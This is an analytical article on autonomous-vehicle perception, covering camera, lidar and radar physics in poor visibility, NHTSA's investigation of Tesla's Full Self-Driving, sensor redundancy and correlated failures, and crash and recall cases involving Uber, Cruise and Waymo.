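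Dolgov has also said that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the job, according to Summify's *The Demo Is Only 1% Of The Work*. That fits his rule well. If the second nine takes 10 times as much effort as the first and the third takes 100 times as much, the first is less than 1% of the total for all three. Under Karpathy's rule, it would be a third.

Both rules are far more hopeful than the scaling laws:

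| Estimate | Cost of cutting failures tenfold once more |
|---|---|
| Karpathy | The same work as the last tenfold cut |
| Dolgov | Ten times the work of the last one |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent, applied to failures | About 3,200 times the data |
| Mobileye's model, with β at 1.25 | 10 billion times the data |

The rows measure different things, which explains much of the gap. A scaling law describes what happens when a company keeps its method and adds data or computing. Karpathy and Dolgov counted all the work, including better designs, mining and simulation, each of which can move a company onto a better scaling curve. That is a reason to expect faster progress than the scaling laws imply, and to doubt that a large fleet is enough by itself.

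Neither rule is a measurement. Karpathy wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, and neither he nor Dolgov has specified whether the nines refer to miles, trips or individual decisions. Until a company publishes its failure rate on one fixed definition over several years, outsiders can't tell which rule fits its cars.

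## What cameras miss in glare, fog, dust and darkness

In glare, fog, dust or darkness, a camera may record almost no trace of a hazard, and more training can't supply information the sensors didn't record. The choice of sensors should therefore matter more here than in other rare situations. Slowing down can make up for a poor view, but only if the software detects that the view is poor. Otherwise the car may miss a hazard and drive on as if the road were clear.

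### How glare and darkness hide a pedestrian

A camera can pick out a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is brighter or darker than the background by more than the random variation in each pixel. Light arrives as separate photons, so the count in a pixel that collects *N* photons on average varies by about √*N* from frame to frame. Suppose each background pixel collects 1,000 photons and each pixel covering a pedestrian collects 900. The difference is 100 and the variation is about 32, so the pedestrian stands out.

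Now low sun hits the lens, which scatters 9,000 extra photons onto every pixel. The difference is still 100 photons, but the variation has grown to √10,000 = 100, so no single pixel shows the pedestrian clearly. Averaging 100 pixels in software cuts the variation tenfold. That is enough to reveal a nearby pedestrian who fills hundreds of pixels, but not a distant one who fills five. If the sunlight fills the pixels completely, they all give the same maximum reading and no software can recover the difference.

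Darkness causes the same problem by reducing the light that reaches the camera. With a hundredth of the original light, photon counts of 1,000 and 900 fall to 10 and 9. The difference is then one photon, while the random variation is about three. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves, and dipped headlights light only a limited stretch of road.

Lidar has a clear advantage over cameras in darkness and glare. It needs no outside light, and it filters out most wavelengths except its own, so low sun affects it much less than a camera. Radar also works normally in low sun.

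### Why lidar also struggles in fog

Fog droplets scatter light from an object away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. The contrast between the object and its background therefore shrinks with distance *Z* as

e^(−β*Z*),

where β measures the thickness of the fog. Meteorologists put the limit of visibility roughly where 5% of the contrast is left. Since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, β is about 3 divided by that distance. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, β is 0.06 per metre. An object 25 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 0.25%.

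A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, and its echo also weakens with the square of the distance. The strength of the echo from distance *R* is proportional to

e^(−2β*R*) ÷ *R*².

A lidar that can just detect a dark object 200 metres away in clear air could detect it only up to 31 metres away in the 50-metre fog. A lidar 100 times more sensitive would reach 59 metres, because fog weakens the signal exponentially with distance. Lidar therefore doesn't solve the problem of thick fog, and the droplets also send back false echoes.

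Experiments support this. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2018), by Mario Bijelic, Tobias Gruber and Werner Ritter, tested four lidars in a fog chamber and found that they reached only about 25 metres once visibility fell below 40 metres. The formula gives 27 metres for that fog. Those lidars are old, but the same physics applies to newer ones.

Radar does far better in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are hundreds of times larger than a typical fog droplet and pass almost undisturbed. Over 100 metres and back in fog with 50-metre visibility, a radar signal loses roughly a tenth of its energy, while a lidar pulse keeps only about six millionths. Very heavy rain weakens the radar signal by a bit over a third, which still leaves plenty. A lidar that detected a pedestrian in the Phoenix dust storm could still fail in a thicker one.

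Glare and darkness are the best argument for lidar, and fog is the best argument for radar. However, it is hard to tell which radar echoes matter.

### The crossing lorries of 2016 and 2019

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Florida drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had a forward camera and a radar, and was travelling at 74 miles an hour on Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver assistance system.

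Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which is a camera failure. The radar had a different problem. Radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor. A trailer crossing at a right angle has no speed of its own in that direction, so the car appears to approach it at the car's own speed, just as it would a bridge or a road sign. A car that braked for all such echoes would brake constantly. Musk said at the time that the radar filtered out what looked like an overhead sign, to avoid false braking.

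That September Tesla changed its software so that radar could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. Its cars would also record where they had safely passed objects that produced large radar echoes, to avoid braking for harmless ones such as bridges. Musk said the change would very probably have saved the driver.

On 1 March 2019, however, a Model 3 in Florida drove under another crossing lorry at about 69 miles an hour. The car's driver, who had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, also died. Tesla told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that the car's vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry as a threat. The NTSB also blamed the lorry drivers for failing to give way and the car drivers for relying too much on the automation.

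These crashes support Tesla's complaint that ordinary radar is hard to combine with cameras. They are much weaker evidence against lidar, which directly measures the position of a trailer's side whether or not the trailer is moving. They also show how a car can fail even if one of its sensors receives a signal from the hazard. In the 2016 crash, according to Musk, the software treated the radar echo as harmless.

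### Comparing the sensors on the same scenes

Researchers can compare sensors directly on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore recorded with cameras, lidar and radar together. Detectors draw a box around each object and are scored from 0 to 100 on mean average precision, which rises as they find more of the objects and falls as they report false ones. *BEVFusion* (Zhijian Liu, Haotian Tang and colleagues, 2022) splits these scores by weather and time of day.

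| Detector | Dry | Rain | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only (BEVDet) | 32.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 13.5 |
| Lidar only (CenterPoint) | 62.9 | 59.2 | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| Cameras and lidar (BEVFusion) | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.5 | 42.8 |

At night, the camera detector's score fell by 60%, the lidar detector's by 44% and the combined detector's by 38%. Lidar works equally well in the dark, so the night scenes must be harder for some reason besides the lack of light, and the camera detector's 60% drop overstates the effect of darkness alone. In rain, the camera detector's score did not fall, and the lidar detector's fell slightly.

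Cameras have improved a lot since then. In 2023 a camera-only detector called StreamPETR scored 67.6 on the benchmark's broader measure, which also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed. CenterPoint, the lidar detector, had scored 67.3, and BEVFusion 72.9. StreamPETR used a much larger neural network than CenterPoint, so the difference in sensors wasn't the only difference between them, but the result still shows that a camera-only system can match a respectable lidar system on average.

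But an average over mostly clear scenes is a poor measure of performance in rare situations. The benchmark also ignores cars more than 50 metres away and pedestrians more than 40 metres away. A car needs 75 metres to stop from motorway speed, so the test leaves out the distances that matter most on motorways.

### Hazard tests of cars on sale

Tests of production cars measure whether the car avoids a crash, which depends on the software as well as the sensors. The best-known result in favour of cameras came in July 2025, when the Chinese car website Dongchedi put 36 models through six staged motorway hazards, including a roadworks site at night. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each avoided five of the six, more than any other car, and several of the cars they beat had lidar.

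The result is good evidence that fitting a lidar doesn't make a driver assistance system competent. It is weaker evidence about bad visibility, since most of the tests checked whether the car would brake or steer in time for a hazard in plain view. Each car had only one run in each situation, so luck also played a part, and a car that passed might fail the next time.

In a March 2025 test by the YouTube presenter Mark Rober, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and again behind a heavy spray of water, while a car fitted with lidar stopped both times. Luminar, which made the lidar, supplied that car, and Autopilot is an older system than Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Rober's Tesla also drove through a wall painted to look like the road ahead, though few drivers will ever meet that hazard.

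The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in 2022 that automatic braking for pedestrians cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no difference on unlit roads at night. Most of the systems used a camera, a radar or both, so the ordinary car radars of the time evidently did not make up for the lack of light.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

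NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024. It had found four reports of Teslas that crashed with the system engaged after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its warning system the next day.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The number of cars rose from an estimated 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, and crashes rose from four to nine, with one death and one injury. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

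The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras and fails to warn the driver properly, not that it lacks radar or lidar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers led the agency to further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and did not give the driver enough warning.

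We can't tell from nine crashes how often this happens. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have caused under-reporting. There is also no figure for how far FSD has driven in glare or fog, so nobody can say whether it crashes more often in these conditions than people, who also crash in them. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

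The investigation also leaves out ordinary darkness and rain, because it counts visibility as reduced only when the car cannot correct the problem itself. The agency notes that headlights may deal with darkness and wipers with rain.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for every message, test record and technical report behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already handed over. It wrote that the document seemed particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving by vision alone.

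Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has described the contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That is a plausible guess from the document's title, but the document might concern the old radar, a better one that Tesla never fitted widely, or only a few kinds of crash.

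In private messages that Electrek published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar, and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replied that high-resolution imaging radars were already available, and Musk did not answer. His argument was reasonable for the radar Tesla removed, but it doesn't justify leaving out a modern imaging radar now.

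In its July letter, NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their speed in each. The answers may be more informative than the document. If NHTSA publishes them, independent engineers could use them to work out a safe speed for each condition, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep them confidential.

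Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's remedy for glare. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and the agency had announced neither a recall nor a finding that the cars have no defect.

### Tesla's remedies

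Tesla has told NHTSA that its updated warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean the update would have prevented them. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

To deal with glare, Tesla uses what it calls direct photon counting, which feeds the camera's raw readings straight to its neural network. Normally, an image processor first turns those readings into a picture that looks right to people. The processor compresses the brightness, which can erase faint differences. For example, a 12-bit raw reading has 4,096 possible levels and an ordinary 8-bit picture has 256, so on average 16 raw levels share each level in the picture.

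Raw readings should help in moderate glare. In the invented example, the pedestrian differs from the background by 100 photons in 10,000, and the network is more likely to find that 1% difference if no processor has rounded it away. But raw readings still include the random variation in the light itself, and a completely filled pixel contains no difference to recover. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that using raw readings eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That can't be true of the worst glare, which fills pixels completely. Raw readings also don't stop a dirty windscreen from scattering sunlight before it reaches the lens, and they can recover only part of what fog removes.

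NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars use the technique and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla has also kept changing the rest of the software. In its notes for version 14.3.1, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)*, Tesla claims the software has a better understanding of "rare and low-visibility scenarios" but gives no measurements.

### Recognising a poor view and slowing down

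A car that knows how far its sensors can detect a hazard can calculate a safe speed. If it takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at *a* metres per second squared, it can stop within a distance *D* as long as

*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) ≤ *D*.

On a wet road, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can safely drive at about 40 miles an hour if it can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead. At 31 metres, the lidar's range in the same fog, the limit is 31 miles an hour. Either kind of car can therefore avoid a crash in fog by driving slowly enough, and one with a good imaging radar might be able to drive faster.

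Estimating *D* is the hard part. A network that finds no objects in a washed-out part of the image may treat that part as empty road. The software has to distinguish a clear view of an empty road from a view too poor to show anything. It can check whether things that should be visible, such as lane markings 100 metres ahead, are missing from the image. A second sensor makes the check easier, because a radar echo from a car that the cameras haven't detected is direct evidence that they are missing something.

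False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose the view is dangerously poor for one minute in every thousand, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. A driver who gets about ten false warnings for each correct one will soon ignore them, and a car that brakes for each will annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. Developers therefore have reason to make the software less sensitive, but it then misses more of the dangerous minutes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these counts, and for any trade-offs it found when it reduced false braking.

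In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It may have done so because of false alarms. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons and any tests of how the change affected safety. A weaker alert is especially risky if drivers trust the system too much. The agency thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It has also asked Tesla to justify its publicity, including a claim that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

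Late warnings are nearly useless. At 30 metres a second, a warning two seconds before impact comes when the car is 60 metres away. A driver who takes a second and a half to react has only half a second left to brake, which at 6 metres per second squared cuts the speed to just 27 metres a second. Slowing the car automatically as soon as the view gets worse would help far more.

In May 2025 a Tesla enthusiast drove through a heavy downpour with FSD version 13.2.9 on a filmed trip. The car limited its own speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions, but didn't show the degraded alert, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025). This one trip shows that the software can slow down in rain, but not how often it fails to do so in fog or glare. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025) lists two changes Tesla made that November: smoother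 recovery from degraded operation and an alert for residue building up on the windscreen.

Tesla's overall crash rates don't settle that question either, because drivers choose when to use FSD and may take over when the weather turns bad. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety data for Europe, acknowledges that lighting may bias its comparison between FSD and manual driving. To reduce the problem, Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities and separated the results by weather and time of day. Fixed routes allow a fairer comparison, but tests in a few cities include only the fog and low sun that happen to occur. On a test track with a fog chamber, a low artificial sun and an unlit pedestrian, testers could repeat the same hazard hundreds of times at different speeds and record when the car detected the pedestrian and when it began to slow down.

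## Whether a second kind of sensor makes failures independent

Glare can hide a pedestrian from a camera while a radar works normally, so a car that carries both should seldom lose both at once. How seldom depends on whether they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a car's cameras miss one hazard in 10,000, and its lidar and radar, treated as a single second system, also miss one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both systems miss the same hazard is

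(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of the cameras' misses have a cause that defeats the lidar and radar as well. Those misses alone occur at a rate of

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 in a million,

which is a hundred times worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause defeats two supposedly independent safeguards at once.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each system misses a hazard with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), both miss with a probability of about

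ρ*p* + *p*².

When ρ is 1% and *p* is one in 10,000, the first term is a hundred times larger than the second. Making both systems ten times better would cut joint misses a hundredfold if their failures were independent, but only about tenfold if the 1% correlation remained. At that point a company gains more by finding the shared causes of failure than by improving either sensor.

### Where shared causes come from

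Some shared causes of failure are physical. Dirt or spray can coat every sensor on the front of a car. Miller recounts that in an early desert race for driverless vehicles, dust from the vehicle ahead obscured both the camera and the lidar, and only the radar could still detect metal obstacles. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop, according to *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW checked its first Level 3 system. Treating sensing and braking as independent therefore underestimates the risk.

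Other shared causes of failure are in the software. A frozen frame or a delay can corrupt the data before the car combines them. A calibration error can misplace objects while each sensor still appears healthy, as Possenti and colleagues note. The software for different sensors can also have similar weaknesses. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to separate from the background. If engineers train the camera and lidar networks on the same drives, and those drives don't include an overturned boat, both networks may fail to detect one even when the sensors record it clearly.

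Misses can coincide even without a shared fault, because some situations are harder than others for every sensor. Suppose one hazard in 100 is hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes half hidden by a parked van. Each of two systems misses one in 100 of the hard hazards and none of the others, so each misses one in 10,000 overall. The two systems fail independently within the hard group, yet both miss one hazard in a million, about the same as if 1% of misses had a shared cause. Rare situations often combine several difficulties, so independence measured in ordinary traffic may not hold there. BMW's method partly addresses this by estimating each sensor's reliability separately for each type of scenario.

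In almost every design, the planner is a shared cause of failure because it relies on both sensor systems. If both systems miss the same hazard once in a million, and the planner mishandles one in 10,000 of the hazards they detect, the car fails about 101 times in a million hazards. The planner causes about 100 of those failures, and a third kind of sensor could prevent at most the other one. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had already detected.

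### When either system can brake, and when both must agree

If either system can brake the car on its own, the car also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Requiring both to agree removes most false alarms, but then the car misses any hazard that either system misses.

As an invented example, suppose a car meets 100,000 hazards in 100 million miles. Each system misses 10 of them and raises 10,000 false alarms, one every 10,000 miles. The systems share 1% of their misses and 1% of their false alarms.

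| Rule | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10 | 10,000 |
| Brake if either system reports a hazard | 0.1 | 19,900 |
| Brake only if both report it | 19.9 | 100 |
| Brake if two of three systems report it | 0.1 to 0.3 | 100 to 300 |

The last row assumes a third system as good as the other two, with the same 1% overlap between each pair. The range depends on whether a shared cause makes two systems fail or all three.

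Braking for an object that isn't there is itself dangerous. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls these false detections "ghosts" and notes that they matter most when a fast car brakes hard with another car close behind. *VaLID* (2024) describes a research system that deals with them by requiring camera detectors to confirm the lidar's detections. The lidar detector it tested reported nonexistent objects at every confidence level, so a stricter threshold alone would not have removed them all.

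BMW's framework applies the two-of-three rule to camera, lidar and radar. In its worked example, engineers test 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. One sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates at about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the whole car to the same standard would take about 100,000 encounters.

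### Musk's claim about conflicting sensors

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, called the combination of lidar and cameras the "right solution", Webull reported. Musk replied on X that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". He asked which sensor should win when they disagree, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer (Electrek, 2025).

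The invented example shows when Musk would be right. If the car brakes only when both systems detect a hazard, adding the second nearly doubles the number of missed hazards, from 10 to 19.9. If either system can trigger braking, the second catches 9.9 hazards that the cameras missed but adds 9,900 false alarms, so only about one in 1,000 of its extra alarms is real. Under this rule, the second system makes the car less safe if a false braking does, on average, more than a thousandth of the harm of a missed hazard.

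That makes the claim plausible for Tesla's old radar, which had trouble telling a crossing lorry from a bridge. A second system with a tenth as many false alarms would add only about 100 false alarms for each hazard it caught. Removing the radar didn't end false braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Tesla had built many of those cars without radar.

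When two sensors disagree, a car doesn't have to pick one, though Musk's question also assumes it does. It can slow gently, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, and it can learn which sensor to trust for what. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes a camera system that mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A lidar would measure a flat panel there, so the conflict would reveal the camera's mistake. Without the lidar, the car would make the same mistake with no conflict to reveal it.

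Waymo's cars combine the raw data from all their sensors rather than choosing between separate conclusions drawn from each one. Thirumalai, who runs the software on those cars, said about ten days before Musk's post that lidar and radar were important to safety "under all conditions", according to Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*. Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in August 2026 that the combined view was "vastly superior to what you get with any one sensor", as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. Both claims come from a company that sells this approach, and neither came with a rate of false braking.

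Musk had also said that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because their sensors conflicted. Waymo began highway service later that year, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*. That disproves the claim that combining sensors makes highway driving impossible, but it doesn't show how often Waymo's cars brake unnecessarily.

### One fused estimate or two separate systems

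Mobileye splits its sensors into two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each has to build a complete picture of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies its rules for keeping a safe distance to each picture separately. To check that each subsystem could drive alone, the company ran two test fleets, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras, according to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). In the finished car, the cameras are the main system, and radar and lidar are the backup.

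Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares adding a second kind of sensor to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The main argument for it, in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, is about testing. Shashua estimates that American drivers have an injury crash about once every 50,000 hours, assuming an average speed of only 10 miles an hour. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would drive 500,000 hours a day. Even if the cars were ten times safer than people, the fleet would have an injury crash about once a day. Shashua therefore wants cars that are 1,000 times safer than people, with one perception failure in 50 million hours.

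To show this with 95% confidence, a company needs about three times that long without a failure, or 150 million hours. If two independent subsystems have to fail together, each one only needs to fail less than once in

√50,000,000 ≈ 7,100 hours,

which takes about 21,000 hours to show. (This treats each hour as one trial.) Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives similar figures, hundreds of millions of hours for a fused system and tens of thousands for separate ones.

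The reduction in test hours shrinks quickly if the subsystems' failures share causes. If 1% of failures are shared, each subsystem has to fail less than once in 500,000 hours, and showing that takes 1.5 million hours of testing. That is still a hundred times less than testing the whole car, but about 70 times more than if the subsystems were independent.

Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, which is true only if the subsystems fail independently. Its 2017 paper made a weaker assumption, that joint mistakes are no more than some constant *c* times as frequent as independence would imply. In the example with 1% shared causes, *c* is 100. The paper argued that *c* should be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects confuse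 radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicted that cameras would miss objects and lidar would report ghosts, which would make the car slow down.

The argument about fog is too optimistic, because lidar also misses distant objects in fog, and a car can't rely on false detections to make it slow down. The argument is stronger for Mobileye's pairing, because its second subsystem also has radar. But the cameras still have no independent backup for reading traffic lights.

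Separate subsystems also lose evidence that is too faint to be convincing until a car combines its sensors' readings. On the other hand, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a fused system designed to rely on all its sensors may not cope with mud on a lens or metal plates that confuse the radar. A Waymo car drove back to its depot with a branch caught on it, which suggests that a fused system can keep driving after losing part of its view, though one trip doesn't show how reliably.

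BMW combines the two designs in a system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A fused estimate handles ordinary driving, while separate camera, lidar and radar channels each check that the car is keeping a safe distance. If two of the three find that it isn't, the car switches to a safe fallback path. BMW's framework also calls for training the channels on separate datasets to make shared mistakes less likely. This seems the best of the three arrangements for a company that has to prove its car is safe, because it keeps the benefits of fusion and lets engineers test each emergency check separately. However, all the checks still rely on the same braking system, and a distance check can't interpret a road worker's sign.

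### How to measure independence

Engineers would need to record whether each system detected each hazard in time, then compare the number of hazards both missed with the number expected if the systems were independent. They would need separate comparisons for night, spray, unusual objects and other difficult conditions, because an average that included easy traffic would hide the overlap. They would also need to identify hazards without relying on the systems under test. If people label objects from lidar data, they will leave out whatever the lidar missed.

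The main obstacle to proving independence is the amount of data needed. At one joint miss per million hazards, engineers need about ten million hazards to see ten joint misses. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Mobileye's shortcut therefore depends on engineering arguments that the failures have different causes, because a company with enough data to prove independence would not need the shortcut.

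Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of small neural networks that classified images of letters, animals and vehicles. The correlation was about 0.71 for two networks trained on the same letters, and training them on different examples reduced it only to 0.58. When five networks each received a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a crude stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25. At that correlation, adding a second system cuts rare failures only about fourfold. Training networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation further but made some of them much less accurate. These were simple tasks with frequent errors, and real cameras and lidars differ far more than two views of a digit, so the figures are a reason not to assume independence, but they are not an estimate for cars.

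Some research on driving data comes closer. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on pedestrians. The camera detectors' performance depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, and the lidar detectors' performance depended more on the pedestrian's speed. These differences should reduce the overlap in misses, but measuring the reduction would require counting the pedestrians that both kinds missed. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records whether a camera detector and a lidar detector found each of about 400,000 objects. It covers one pair of detectors and no radar. If joint misses were one in a million, this sample would probably contain none. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes standard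 object-by-object measures for several detectors working together.

No robotaxi company appears to have published such figures for its own cars. A company with a fused system could estimate them by replaying recorded drives without the data from one kind of sensor and counting the hazards the software missed. Waymo has already trained models without some of its sensors, but it hasn't published these figures.

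## Failures of lidar-equipped cars, and whether sensing was the cause

When a robotaxi company decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the fault and the remedy, which is usually a software update. These reports, along with investigations by the NTSB and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), often show what a car had detected before it made a mistake. In most of the clear cases since 2018, the car had detected the hazard but responded badly.

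### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with lidar, radar and cameras, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. When radar detected her, the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour and was about 110 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 32 metres.

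The software kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a marked crossing. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, but the car didn't brake because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent emergency stops for false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Braking immediately would have cut the impact speed to about 23.

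Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, and the operator was watching a video on a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later removed the delay and left the Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, revised software using the same kinds of sensors began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

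In the Cruise crash, the car also followed a sensible rule in a situation that engineers had not designed the rule for. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software classified this as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after one, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, and the car dragged the woman about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had recorded her legs throughout. The software had briefly detected them but never identified or tracked a person there. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them stationary after such a collision.

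### Waymo's first three recalls

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo in that lane hit the pickup from behind, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit it too. Nobody was hurt. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its filing with NHTSA, that the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. Vehicles normally move roughly the way they are pointing, and this one didn't. Waymo updated the software and recalled all 444 of its driverless cars.

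The second collision shows a disadvantage of using the same driving system in every car. If a human driver misjudges something unusual, the next driver may well get it right, but cars with the same software and sensors are likely to make the same mistake. The advantage is that one update can correct the mistake in every car.

Five months later an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The sensors had detected the pole, but the software had given it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The map should have prevented the crash anyway, but it lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo told the regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that it had corrected both the software and the map.

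In his blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman notes that the car was pulling over when it crashed, and guesses that it could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Poles and pull-overs are both common, but testing each separately would not necessarily have revealed that the software handled the combination badly.

The third recall is harder to interpret. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo blamed either the way the software detected the object or the way it responded, without saying how many collisions each caused. Some may have been failures of detection. If a lidar's scan layers are a tenth of a degree apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick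 can fall between them. A sagging chain will cross some layers, but it may return only a few scattered points. Waymo finished installing new software on 26 December 2024 and claimed only that the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo driving around one. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records the investigation that NHTSA opened the next month. In a letter to Waymo that December, NHTSA described the car passing close to students who were getting off, turning left across the front of the bus and then passing the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

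According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

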